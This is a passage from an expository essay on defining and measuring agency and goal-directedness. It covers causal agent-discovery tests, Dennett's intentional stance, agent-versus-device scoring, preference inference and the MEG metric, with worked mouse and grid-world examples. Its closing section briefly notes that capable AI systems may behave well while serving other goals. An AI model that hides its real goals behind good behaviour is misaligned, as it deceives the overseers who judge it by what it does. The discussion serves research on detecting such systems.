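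Each of these then gets a second variable, called its mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that determines the first variable from its causes. The mechanism behind X is the state of the ice, given by the probability p = 0.75 that the mouse ends up where it meant to go. The mechanism behind U is the probability q = 0.9 that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism behind D is the mouse's policy.

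Causal models usually have no arrows between mechanisms. For example, moving the cheese doesn't make the ice more slippery. But it may well change the policy of a mouse that wants cheese. Kenton and colleagues try to identify agents by looking for such arrows between mechanisms.

An intervention on a mechanism has to last long enough for the mouse to detect it. An experimenter who puts the mouse in the left-hand square once changes X for that trial only, and the mouse learns nothing about what its moves usually do. If the experimenter changes the ice for the next hundred trials, a mouse that learns from experience can adjust, and we can observe its new policy once it has settled.

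### A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that turns right

A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it goes left, the probability is 0.30. So a mouse that wants cheese goes right, and so does a clockwork mouse that always goes right. They reach the cheese equally often, and we could watch them for years without learning which was which. Here is what each does after various interventions on the ice and the cheese:

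| Intervention | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Cheese-seeking mouse | Clockwork mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left | Right |
| Ice reverses most moves (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left | Right |
| Both of these changes | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right | Right |
| Ice slightly worse (p = 0.6) | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right | Right |

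Moving the cheese or reversing the effect of the ice distinguishes the two mice. Doing both at once doesn't, nor does making the ice slightly worse, because going right is still the better choice in either case. So when a system doesn't react to a change, it may be because it had no reason to.

The cheese-seeking mouse responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, though it presumably doesn't care about ice for its own sake. We can check this by tossing a coin to decide whether the mouse gets fed, regardless of where it ends up. If we then change the ice, the mouse has no reason to change direction, because where it ends up mattered only as a means to the cheese.

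A system might also respond to a change for reasons unrelated to the effects of its actions. Suppose the cheese is so heavy that the floor tilts toward it, and a toy mouse with loose wheels rolls downhill, so that its direction depends on where the cheese is. To rule out such cases, we carry each mouse to a random square whichever way it sets off, and then move the cheese. The cheese-seeking mouse has no reason to change direction, since its direction no longer affects where it ends up, but the toy still sets off downhill toward the cheese's new position.

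The full procedure works like this:

1. List the variables, with a mechanism for each.
2. Take every pair in turn, mechanisms included. Hold everything else fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
3. Take each arrow from the mechanism behind a variable W to the mechanism behind a variable V. Mark it if V's mechanism still responds when W has no further effects, but stops responding when V has none.
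4. For each marked arrow, label V a decision and W something that the decision is meant to achieve.

For the mouse, the only marked arrow runs from the mechanism behind the cheese to the policy, so the direction is a decision and the cheese is its goal. A graph with no marked arrows contains no agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions. Agents must choose optimally after every change and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to give each variable any rule. If a person and a helpful robot share a goal, the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent, so the theorem excludes such cases. The theorem also assumes that only a decision can have a mechanism with a marked arrow running into it, so it can't be used to show that everything that adapts in this way is an agent.

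### The pebble, the thermostat and the printed card

The pebble sliding across the ice fails the test. If we dig a hole or put a rock crusher in its path, it will still slide in. Physical laws are the standard example of mechanisms that don't respond to other mechanisms. For instance, the law that relates temperature to altitude is the same in flat countries as in mountainous ones.

SilasBarta might reply that nobody has told the pebble about the crusher. The definition allows this reply, since it requires that the system be able to find out about the change. But telling the mouse means giving it a run of trials on the new ice, and we can see its policy change as a result, whereas no number of trials will make the pebble swerve.

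The one-or-zero utility function doesn't make the pebble an agent either. It assigns 1 to whatever the pebble does, but for that utility to be a variable in the graph, an experimenter must be able to change the rule behind it. If the experimenter assigns the 1 to swerving instead, the pebble still doesn't swerve. The observer can rewrite the function to fit the pebble again, but then the utility is responding to the policy, when the policy should respond to the utility.

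A marble in a bowl did fairly well when we only tapped it, but it does badly on this test. It rolls to the bottom even if we put a trapdoor there. The marble does roll outward if we turn the bowl over, but it would start to do so even if we caught it after a millimeter and put it back, so the change in direction doesn't depend on where the rolling leads.

An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it doesn't adapt to the air conditioner. A thermostat would pass if it tried the switch in each position for ten minutes, recorded how warm the room got, and used whichever position worked better. It would also come close to being a could/should/would agent, since it would compare two results and act on the better one.

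A fixed look-up table fails for the same reason as the clockwork mouse, because nothing rewrites the table when its outputs start to have new effects. However, the table's inputs might include information about those effects. Imagine a toy mouse with sensors for the ice and the cheese and a printed card:

| | Cheese usually on the right | Cheese usually on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Ice seldom reverses a move | Right | Left |
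| Ice usually reverses a move | Left | Right |

This toy matches the cheese-seeking mouse after every intervention we tried. With a few more entries for cases where the experimenter cuts a connection, it would pass the whole procedure. But the toy doesn't compare anything, because whoever printed the card already did the comparing. So a system can pass the causal test without being a could/should/would agent.

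Whether the toy passes depends on what we call its policy. The policy changes with the ice if it is the entry the toy is currently using, but never changes if it is the whole card, with the sensor readings as inputs. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out the same problem with a mouse that sees where the cheese is and goes toward it. The procedure finds an agent if we label the cheese's position a mechanism, but not if we label it an ordinary variable, although the causal structure is the same. Kenton and colleagues never define what makes something a mechanism.

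Ryan Carey raised this difficulty in the comments on *Discovering Agents* (2022), a forum summary of the paper by its first author, zac_kenton. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and doubted that such questions have right answers. In his view, the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that repetition gives a natural way to distinguish ordinary variables from mechanisms. If a gambler plays the same slot machines every night, his choice of machine and his winnings are settled afresh each time, so they are ordinary variables. The odds and his way of choosing, or policy, carry over from one night to the next, so they are mechanisms. The odds affect what he wins on Monday, which affects how he chooses on Tuesday. If we leave Monday's details out of the graph, an arrow runs directly from the odds to his policy.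 Ånestrand (2024) works out this step in general in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, starting from a model of a learning process and deriving a graph of the system after it has settled down.

This helps with mice and gamblers, but less with people who think while they act. In a comment on *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objected that such agents can change their policy because of a single event, so we can't assume that a policy stays fixed during a round.

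### Counting whoever made it

If the thermostat's designers had known that the switch would control an air conditioner, they would have wired it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. They treat programs the same way if they were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. Once training stops, the program's policy is generally frozen and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. But training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the program together with its training process is an agent.

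| System | By itself | With the process that made it |
|---|---|---|
| Pebble sliding on ice | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, because its designers would have changed the wiring |
| Frozen trained program | Generally no | Yes, because training would have produced another policy |
| Fixed look-up table | No | Yes, if its author would have written other entries |
| Spinal reflex | No | Yes, because evolution would have produced another reflex |
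| Person | Yes | Yes |

In his reply to Carey, Everitt compared reflexes to thermostats, which get their agency from the people who designed them. He suggested the name "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without being redesigned or re-evolved. Humans would qualify and ants probably wouldn't. Salamon excluded evolution because it doesn't estimate in advance how its variants will do. Evolution fares better under the causal test, which requires only that the outcome would have been different if different behavior had been more successful.

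Leventov complained that most readers think of agents as physical objects and will find it strange to call a thermostat plus its history an agent. I think the worse problem is that including the history makes the test too easy to pass. A plumber who picks a pebble to block a pipe would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the pebble and the plumber together pass because of the plumber. SilasBarta's question was about the pebble, so we have to leave the plumber out to answer it.

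Counting the maker makes sense for other questions. Someone who wants to know why a trained program steers toward a certain result will find much of the explanation in its training, even if the finished program can no longer adapt. Kenton and colleagues had this purpose in mind, and they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

### What the experimenter chooses and can't do

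Leaving out a variable can also hide the maker's role. Kenton and colleagues consider a graph with variables for a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three included, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because its mechanism then represents everything that led to it, including the designer. If we leave out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. The labels therefore depend on which variables we include, and some philosophers and computer scientists think the same is true of agency in general.

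The experiments may also be impossible to carry out. With ten variables that have two settings each, there are 90 ordered pairs to test, and each pair has to be tested under 256 combinations of settings for the other eight variables. zac_kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, but this counts only the pairs and not the combinations. Also, nobody can intervene on some mechanisms. Leventov argued that if such a mechanism shows up only through the variable it governs, it is a product of the modeler's imagination.

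Everitt answered a related complaint by saying that the aim was to clarify concepts, for which practical algorithms were almost irrelevant. According to a further reply in the *Discovering Agents* thread, it is enough that someone could run the experiment in principle. SilasBarta had argued that "possible in principle" would make the pebble count as an agent again when the task was to extract its alternatives. That doesn't happen here, because the pebble wouldn't swerve in a hypothetical experiment either.

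Showing that something isn't an agent is harder than showing that it is. One suitable response is enough to identify an agent, but a system that hasn't responded might still respond to an intervention we haven't tried. The procedure also doesn't distinguish between systems that adapt to very different degrees. For example, a mouse might learn where the cheese is but never learn about the ice. When the ice reverses most moves, this mouse keeps going right and gets the cheese 30% of the time instead of 70%. It still changes direction when we move the cheese, so it counts as an agent, just like a mouse that adapts to every change.

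In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues prefer to treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They would measure how quickly a system adapts, how well it does afterward compared with before, and how many kinds of change it can handle. A person who feels cold adapts quickly by putting on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur.

### Adding a model of outcomes, and adding up the parts

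Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turned the causal definition into three conditions that a system can meet to different degrees. It must produce actions that serve some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat meets only the first. A robotic gripper that adjusts its grasp after failures meets all three, and a person meets them more fully. Miehling and colleagues also note that a language model adjusts its responses to the conversation while its parameters stay the same, so freezing a trained program's parameters doesn't necessarily freeze its behavior.

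The requirement to represent outcomes isn't in the original definition, and it brings the test closer to Salamon's. The toy mouse with the printed card would probably fail this requirement, because the card lists directions and has nothing about cheese. But we have to look inside the system again to check whether it represents outcomes.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a more mathematical extension in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They call a system an agent if its policy is always a rational response to some utility function. Here too, everything qualifies with a constant utility function, as they point out, so they define a "non-trivial" agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. This excludes the sliding pebble if its behavior is the same in every setting. It doesn't exclude the toy that rolls toward the heavy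 cheese, because the toy's direction changes and a constant function makes every direction rational. To exclude the toy, we still need to check whether it responds when its direction has no effects.

Jørgensen and colleagues were mainly interested in agents made of smaller parts. Their example is an actor-critic system, a learning program in which an actor picks the actions that a critic rates highly, while the critic tries to predict the reward. Neither part aims at the reward itself. Kenton and colleagues had found two agents in a detailed graph of this system and one in a simplified graph, but had not shown why the simplification was legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that it was, and that the single agent in the simplified graph maximizes the reward.

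They also prove a result that bears on heaps of pebbles. If no part of a system adapts, meaning that the rule behind each part stays the same whatever happens to the other rules, then the whole can't be a non-trivial agent. This holds as long as the description of the whole captures its inputs in full and every change that description allows corresponds to some change in the parts.

Whether it is useful to treat a group of people as an agent can depend on how the group makes decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries and 1,000 citizens, with each country choosing how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When countries took the median vote, the average error was 0.142, compared with 1.248 for predicting the old levels. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, treating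 the country as an agent was useless, with an error of 5.077 compared with 4.645 for predicting the old average.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) criticizes Kenton and colleagues, among others, for modeling agents from the outside. It argues that predicting what a system will do doesn't explain the mechanism behind it, and that different observers may reach different verdicts. The first point is a little unfair to the causal test, which goes beyond prediction by establishing that the mouse changes direction *because* someone changed the ice. But the test doesn't reveal what happens in between. The mouse could be comparing left with right, or it could be following a printed card.

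## Comparing the agent description with a plain mechanical one

The tests so far look for something that agents have and pebbles lack, such as a comparison of alternatives or a policy that adapts. Another response is to accept SilasBarta's main point, that perhaps we can describe anything as an agent, but add that the description only helps with some things. If you throw a brick at a man, you can predict that he will duck because he doesn't want it to hit him. Working this out from the light entering his eyes and the signals in his nerves would be hopeless. If you throw the brick at a pebble, you need to know some masses and speeds, and describing the pebble as wanting something doesn't improve your prediction.

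SilasBarta originally claimed that describing any object as an agent hardly complicates the model, but we also need to know how useful that description is.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post, summarizes them from his essay *True Believers*. From the physical stance, we would predict a chess computer's next move by following the currents in its chips. From the design stance, we ignore the chips, assume that the program works as designed, and go through its instructions. From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and ask what such a player would do.

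Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires consists in being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. On this view, we first find that the intentional stance works for a machine and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations, whereas tests that look inside a system start by finding a representation and conclude from it that the system is an agent. There may be nothing in an ant that we could point to as a map of its surroundings, because the information is implicit in how the whole ant is organized.

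He didn't think this made agency a matter of taste. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, and who would no more need to regard us as believers than we need to regard a thermostat as one. He thought they would still miss a real pattern in our behavior. Biehl and Virgo deliberately left out this comparison of stances and required only that an interpretation be consistent, so a pebble could meet their conditions by "believing" in a second pebble.

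### When a pattern is real

Dennett's Martians are missing something only if the pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates this idea with small pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The program that printed them alternated ten black dots with ten white ones to make a row of black bars, but Dennett had it print some of the dots wrongly. The bars are nearly perfect in one picture, while another has so many errors that nobody could see any bars.

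Suppose we want to send one of these pictures to somebody else. We can always send it dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. If only one dot in a hundred is wrong, it is much shorter to send the rule and then the exceptions, which take about 73 bits in an efficient code. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the exceptions take about 730 bits, and if half are wrong they take all 900, so the rule saves nothing. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever finds that description. (The code matters. Simply listing the position of each wrong dot takes about 10 bits per dot, which for a quarter of the dots comes to 2,250 bits.)

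More than one pattern can be real in the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones sees the bars and treats every deviation from them as noise, while Brown has found some regularity in the deviations. Brown makes fewer mistakes but does much more work for each prediction. Both can get rich betting on the next dot, and Dennett sees no need to decide which of them has found the true pattern.

He then applied this to agents, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the future of the grid perfectly. In principle, you could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess against itself. It would need about 10¹³ cells, and a screen showing them at a millimeter each would be three kilometers across. To predict a move from the rule, you would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands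 of steps. If you realized that the computer was playing chess, you could predict the move by looking for White's best one. You would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and wreck it, but you would save an enormous amount of work.

To use this shortcut, you need to know which groups of cells stand for which chess moves. Millhouse (2021) thinks we should measure this translation, so that a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate its physical states into the pattern. This would exclude the rock in the sun that was supposed to be a light switch, because its list of labels grew by one every minute, while the chess player's list stays the same length through every game.

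### The stone, the thermostat and the Go program

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg took three of Dennett's examples and tried to express the comparison mathematically. They call a system a "device" when we describe it by how its inputs lead to its outputs, without mentioning a goal.

A thrown stone follows a parabola. Newton's laws explain this path, but a goal of reaching the ground doesn't, because many other paths also lead there. SilasBarta could answer that the stone wants to follow Newton's laws, which does give the right path. He would also be right that this adds very little complexity to the model. But like the pebble's preference for obeying physics, it adds nothing to the predictions, so the device description is still slightly better.

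A thermostat can be described as a device that starts heating if the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent that aims to keep the temperature near the setting. The two descriptions are about equally simple, and Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as the borderline case.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett suggests that describing a system by its goal adds something to a mechanical description when the goal links many different mechanisms. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. A physiologist who listed the mechanisms involved would probably find no feature common to all of them that wasn't also found in mechanisms unrelated to food. The goal of getting food links them, and the list would leave that out. A thermostat has only one mechanism, so its goal doesn't link different mechanisms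 in this way.

Dennett makes a related point about what a thermostat's "beliefs" are about. The same control unit could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to different equipment, so we can say only that it "believes" some quantity is too high or too low. As we gave it eyes and several ways of measuring warmth, it would become harder to move to the water tank without rebuilding it, and more reasonable to say that its beliefs were about the room.

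The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. The network can choose good moves without look-ahead. Its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is six words. Orseau and colleagues therefore regard it as a strong case for the intentional stance, even though it only reacts to the board. Salamon presumably wouldn't count it as a CSA, because it doesn't estimate what would follow from each move.

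The six-word description predicts a move only for someone who can work out which moves win at Go, and even a good player can't get an exact prediction from it. Dennett estimated that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves, which would leave three candidates out of thirty. The list of numbers gives the exact move, so a fair comparison has to count accuracy and the calculation required as well as length.

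### Scoring agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues handle accuracy by asking how probable each kind of description makes the behavior we have seen. They start with a set of possible devices, and give each device d a weight w_d according to how plausible it was beforehand. The weighted average of the probabilities that these devices give to the observed behavior is

M_d = Σ w_d · P(behavior | device d).

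They do the same for a set of possible goals u. The agent with goal u usually takes the best available action for reaching u, but makes mistakes at some unknown rate:

M_g = Σ w_u · P(behavior | agent with goal u).

They consider "agent" and "device" equally likely at the start. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this in a simple grid world with walls and four balloons, colored red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves up, down, left or right, and the observer has to decide whether it is an agent heading for one of the balloons, which gives four possible goals. A device's move depends on what is directly in front of it (six possibilities) and which way it last moved (four). That makes 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ deterministic devices, on the order of 10¹⁴.

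The numbers below are the negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower number means a better fit. A difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
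| Heads for magenta, then turns back for green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (0.92) |

Most of these verdicts are unsurprising. The trip to the blue balloon shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The triangle that changed goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to do so occasionally. Without that allowance, its score as an agent was 92.1 and it would have counted as a device.

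Two of the verdicts mean less than they seem. The calculation shows only that the wall-follower wasn't heading for a balloon. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might want to say it "wants to avoid walls", but that goal was not on the list. The random walker counts as a device with probability 0.92, although neither description fits it well, and treating each move as a roll of a fair four-sided die would have given a better score than both, 138.6. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the method can't classify something as neither.

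### Ten steps along a corridor

A small example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose the triangle starts at one end of an L-shaped corridor, facing right. It takes five steps right, reaches a wall, and then takes five steps up to a balloon. Each of the ten steps is the single best move toward that balloon.

Even if the triangle is an agent with this goal, we don't know how often it makes mistakes. Orseau and colleagues start by treating all error rates as equally likely, which gives the first correct step a probability of 1/2. After one correct step, the probability of another is 2/3, then 3/4, and so on up to 10/11. The product of these ten probabilities is 1/11. The goal was one of four, so it has a weight of 1/4. If we assume the other three goals contribute nothing, M_g = 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44.

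If the triangle is a device, we have to learn what it does in each context separately. The first move in a new context has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move each time that context comes up again, that move's probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8.

| In front | Last move | Next move | Times | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Right | Right | 5 | 1/56 |
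| Wall | Right | Up | 1 | 1/4 |
| Empty | Up | Up | 3 | 1/20 |
| Balloon | Up | Up | 1 | 1/4 |

So M_d = 1/(56 × 4 × 20 × 4) = 1/17,920, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is

(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/17,920) ≈ 0.998.

Suppose the triangle makes the same ten moves, but the observer considers 10,000 equally likely goals instead of four, and again only one of them contributes to M_g. M_g falls to 1/110,000, and the probability of an agent falls to about 0.14. With about 1,630 goals, the two descriptions would be equally likely.

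M_d also depends on the observer's assumptions. If an engineer knew that the triangle was either an agent or one of 100 equally likely machines from a catalogue, and that only one of those machines would have made these ten moves, the engineer would set M_d at 1/100. With four goals, the probability of an agent would then be about 0.69.

Giving agents and devices equal chances at the start therefore isn't fully neutral, because the result also depends on how many goals split the agents' half and how many devices split the other. A vague idea of what goal the system might have counts against the agent description, and a vague idea of how it might work counts against the device description. This is reasonable, because a goal we thought of in advance deserves more credit than one we picked from a long list afterward. But it also means that the answer depends partly on the observer, as Orseau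 and colleagues acknowledge.

The formulas also favor agents in some cases where they shouldn't. Suppose a clockwork toy that only ever goes right is in a straight corridor, with a balloon ten steps ahead. The toy meets one context nine times and another once, so M_d = 1/220 × 1/4 = 1/880. M_g is still 1/44, so the formulas give a probability of 0.95 that the toy is an agent. M_d is lower because "go right" has to be learned from scratch under the device description, while only the toy's reliability has to be learned under the agent description. Turning the toy around would immediately show that it isn't seeking the balloon, but someone who only watches the one trip can't run that test.

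### Why behavior can't settle it without a prior

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows how much depends on the weights. It describes an agent's beliefs and goal together by an imagined environment that sometimes sends a "success" signal. The agent can't see the signal, but tries to make it occur at least once. The paper proves that for every deterministic system, there is an environment of this kind in which the system's behavior is the only optimal behavior. In the simplest one, any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. This is close to the one-or-zero utility function, except that the scoring is now part of the environment the system is said to believe in.

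McGregor and colleagues call this a "no-go theorem" for anyone who hopes to recognize agents by some special feature of their behavior, and they name the method of Orseau and colleagues as one that must address it. The theorem doesn't refute the method, which never assumed that only some systems have an agent description. But because a suitable goal is always available, the whole difference between a pebble and a person has to come from the weights.

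McGregor and colleagues show that it doesn't narrow things down to require the description to carry over from one moment to the next, so that an observer can't make up new beliefs whenever the old ones stop fitting. If a description fits now, an updated version will fit later, as long as the update always assumes that the system hasn't succeeded yet. For example, suppose a player either wins at the first step, with probability 0.9, and moves to room X, or loses and moves to room Y, without being told which. In X, action A would win again, and in Y only action B wins. The player needs to win only once, so B is the right choice even though X is nine times as likely. An observer can describe this player as believing that it is in Y, because the update assumes that it lost the first step.

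They admit that their framework gives no way to judge one description better or more natural than another. They suspect the answer involves limits on what a system can compute.

### Allowing every program

One way to avoid choosing a list of goals and devices by hand is to include every possible program and give shorter programs more weight. Orseau and colleagues consider the standard version, developed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight.

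This universal prior blurs the contrast we wanted to measure. The list of devices now includes programs that consist of a goal and a planner that works out the best action for any goal. So whenever a short agent description exists, there is also a device description that is longer only by the length of the planner. AlphaGo's long list of numbers no longer counts against the device description, because "search for a move that wins at Go, and output it" is a device too. The agent description's advantage is at most the length of the planner, however skillful the system is and however long we watch it. That might still be a few hundred bits, which is a lot in terms of odds, but it depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for planning, the advantage would almost vanish.

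Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior also takes account of how long a program runs. It penalizes a device that contains a planner for the time spent searching, so the device is no longer nearly as good as the agent description. But Orseau and colleagues don't count the time agents take to work out their best actions, which creates the opposite problem. If we can rewrite any device as an agent, every device can avoid the running-time penalty this way, and everything starts to look like an agent.

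Their remedy is to count the length of the goal twice, so that a goal of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). Suppose a program for a stone's path takes 1,000 bits. The goal of following that path has to contain the same program, so it takes a little over 1,000 bits, which count as more than 2,000. The device description then scores higher unless the program is extraordinarily slow. If the goal of winning at Go takes 500 bits, it counts as 1,000, still far less than the millions of bits in the network. These results are sensible, but Orseau and colleagues present the double counting only as a compensating penalty on agents. They used neither of these priors in the grid world.

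### A simple account of the wrong goal

Orseau and colleagues also assume that an agent plans well apart from occasional random mistakes. People make systematic mistakes, so to learn what they want, we also need to learn how they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* whether we could learn both by looking for the simplest explanation.

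They treat a planner p as anything that turns a reward function R into a policy π. A pair (p, R) explains someone's behavior if p(R) = π. For any policy at all, at least three pairs do this:

1. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything.
2. A planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
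3. A planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

We learn nothing about the person from any of these explanations, but they are all about as simple as an explanation can be. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behavior, and these contain hardly anything more. A sensible explanation probably has to contain a good deal more. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include how much of each price came from desire and how much from error. Armstrong and Mindermann use examples like this to argue that sensible explanations need more information, but they don't claim to have proved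 it.

They do prove, for any reasonable programming language, that we can't tell a goal from its opposite by choosing the simpler description. If we reverse both the planner and the reward, the behavior stays the same and the description is hardly any longer. A man who tries to stay healthy and does it fairly well behaves exactly like a man who tries to ruin his health and does it very badly.

Simplicity still fails as a criterion here when running time is counted, as an appendix to the paper shows. The planner that ignores the reward is no slower than the policy itself. The planner in the second pair can also be fast if it can read the reward function's code, because it can then find the policy inside and run it directly, rather than once for every action it considers.

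This problem is more serious when we want to know what a system's goal is than when we only want to know whether it has one. The healthy man is an agent on either reading. But the first pair matters for both questions, because a planner that ignores its reward is a device. If we judge by simplicity alone, a device description of a person will therefore always rank among the best. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by fixing the planner in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann would call that a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as acting rationally, which we can't learn by watching.

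Looking inside an agent may help reveal its goals. In their example, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, and she calls instead of folding. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. Her behavior is the same in both cases, but her goals are opposite. If we could read her program, we would see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it, provided that the variable called "chance of winning" represents that.

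### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett, but they give each system a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. To calculate MEG, we choose a utility function U and measure how well it predicts the system's decisions.

A goal alone doesn't predict anything definite, because an agent may pursue it well or badly. So for every level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves this level while being as random as possible in every other respect. Then they choose whichever of these policies best predicts the actual one:

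MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy and π′ is one of the policies built from the goal. D is a decision, Pa_D is what the system observes before it decides, and |D| is the number of options. The last term is what random guessing would give, so the score is how much the goal improves on random guessing.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes one way or the other. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese gives that move an 80% probability, for an average log-probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19.

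| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is just as predictable from the cheese's location as one that always finds it, and MacDermott and colleagues chose not to give such a mouse a negative score. They prove that the score doesn't change if we multiply the utilities by a constant, and that it is zero for anything the system can't influence. The maximum score grows with the size of the problem, because a larger problem gives more chances to see that the system isn't guessing. A game of forty moves with thirty options each could give a score of 136.

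If we don't know the goal, we can try many utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small grid world with a cliff and a gust of wind, using a neural network to search for the utility function. Policies that moved at random more often scored lower. When scored on the real reward, a policy that moved at random a tenth of the time got 2.4, while one that did so half the time got 0.20.

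Enlarging the target from one square to four also made the task easier. The score of the best policy for the real reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9 (16.8 with three squares), because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best utility function the search could find stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy kept heading for the nearest squares, as if only those were rewarded.

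The one-or-zero function would give every deterministic policy a perfect score if the utility could depend on the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the utility depend only on certain other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they say it wouldn't be very informative to measure how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces.

This excludes the tautology but not the marble in the bowl. If we treat rolling left or right as the marble's decision and the middle of the bowl as its target, the marble scores 0.69, the same as a perfect cheese-seeking mouse, because it always rolls toward the middle. MEG compares the goal with random guessing, which is easy to beat when predicting a marble. Dennett compared the goal with the physical description, and gravity predicts the marble at least as well as any goal does. To work as a test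 for agents, MEG needs to be combined with a score for the best mechanical description, which M_d was meant to provide.

The score also depends on the conditions in which we watch a system. A clockwork mouse that always goes right scores 0 when the cheese is equally often on either side, but 0.69 when the cheese is always on the right. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one might solve this by recalculating the score after changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do.

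### Scores for language models

More recent work is mostly about AI systems, where it matters in practice whether a system has its own goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines methods that rely on behavior and methods that look for goals inside a system, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The corridor example supports part of this conclusion, since the same ten steps gave 0.998 or 0.14 depending on the observer's list of goals. But the result isn't arbitrary, because two observers with the same list would get the same number.

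*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines evidence about what models do with evidence about what they represent internally. It uses both because good behavior is weaker evidence of good goals in more capable systems, which may behave well to serve other goals. Alice's poker game showed the same problem, since two opposite goals could explain the same move.

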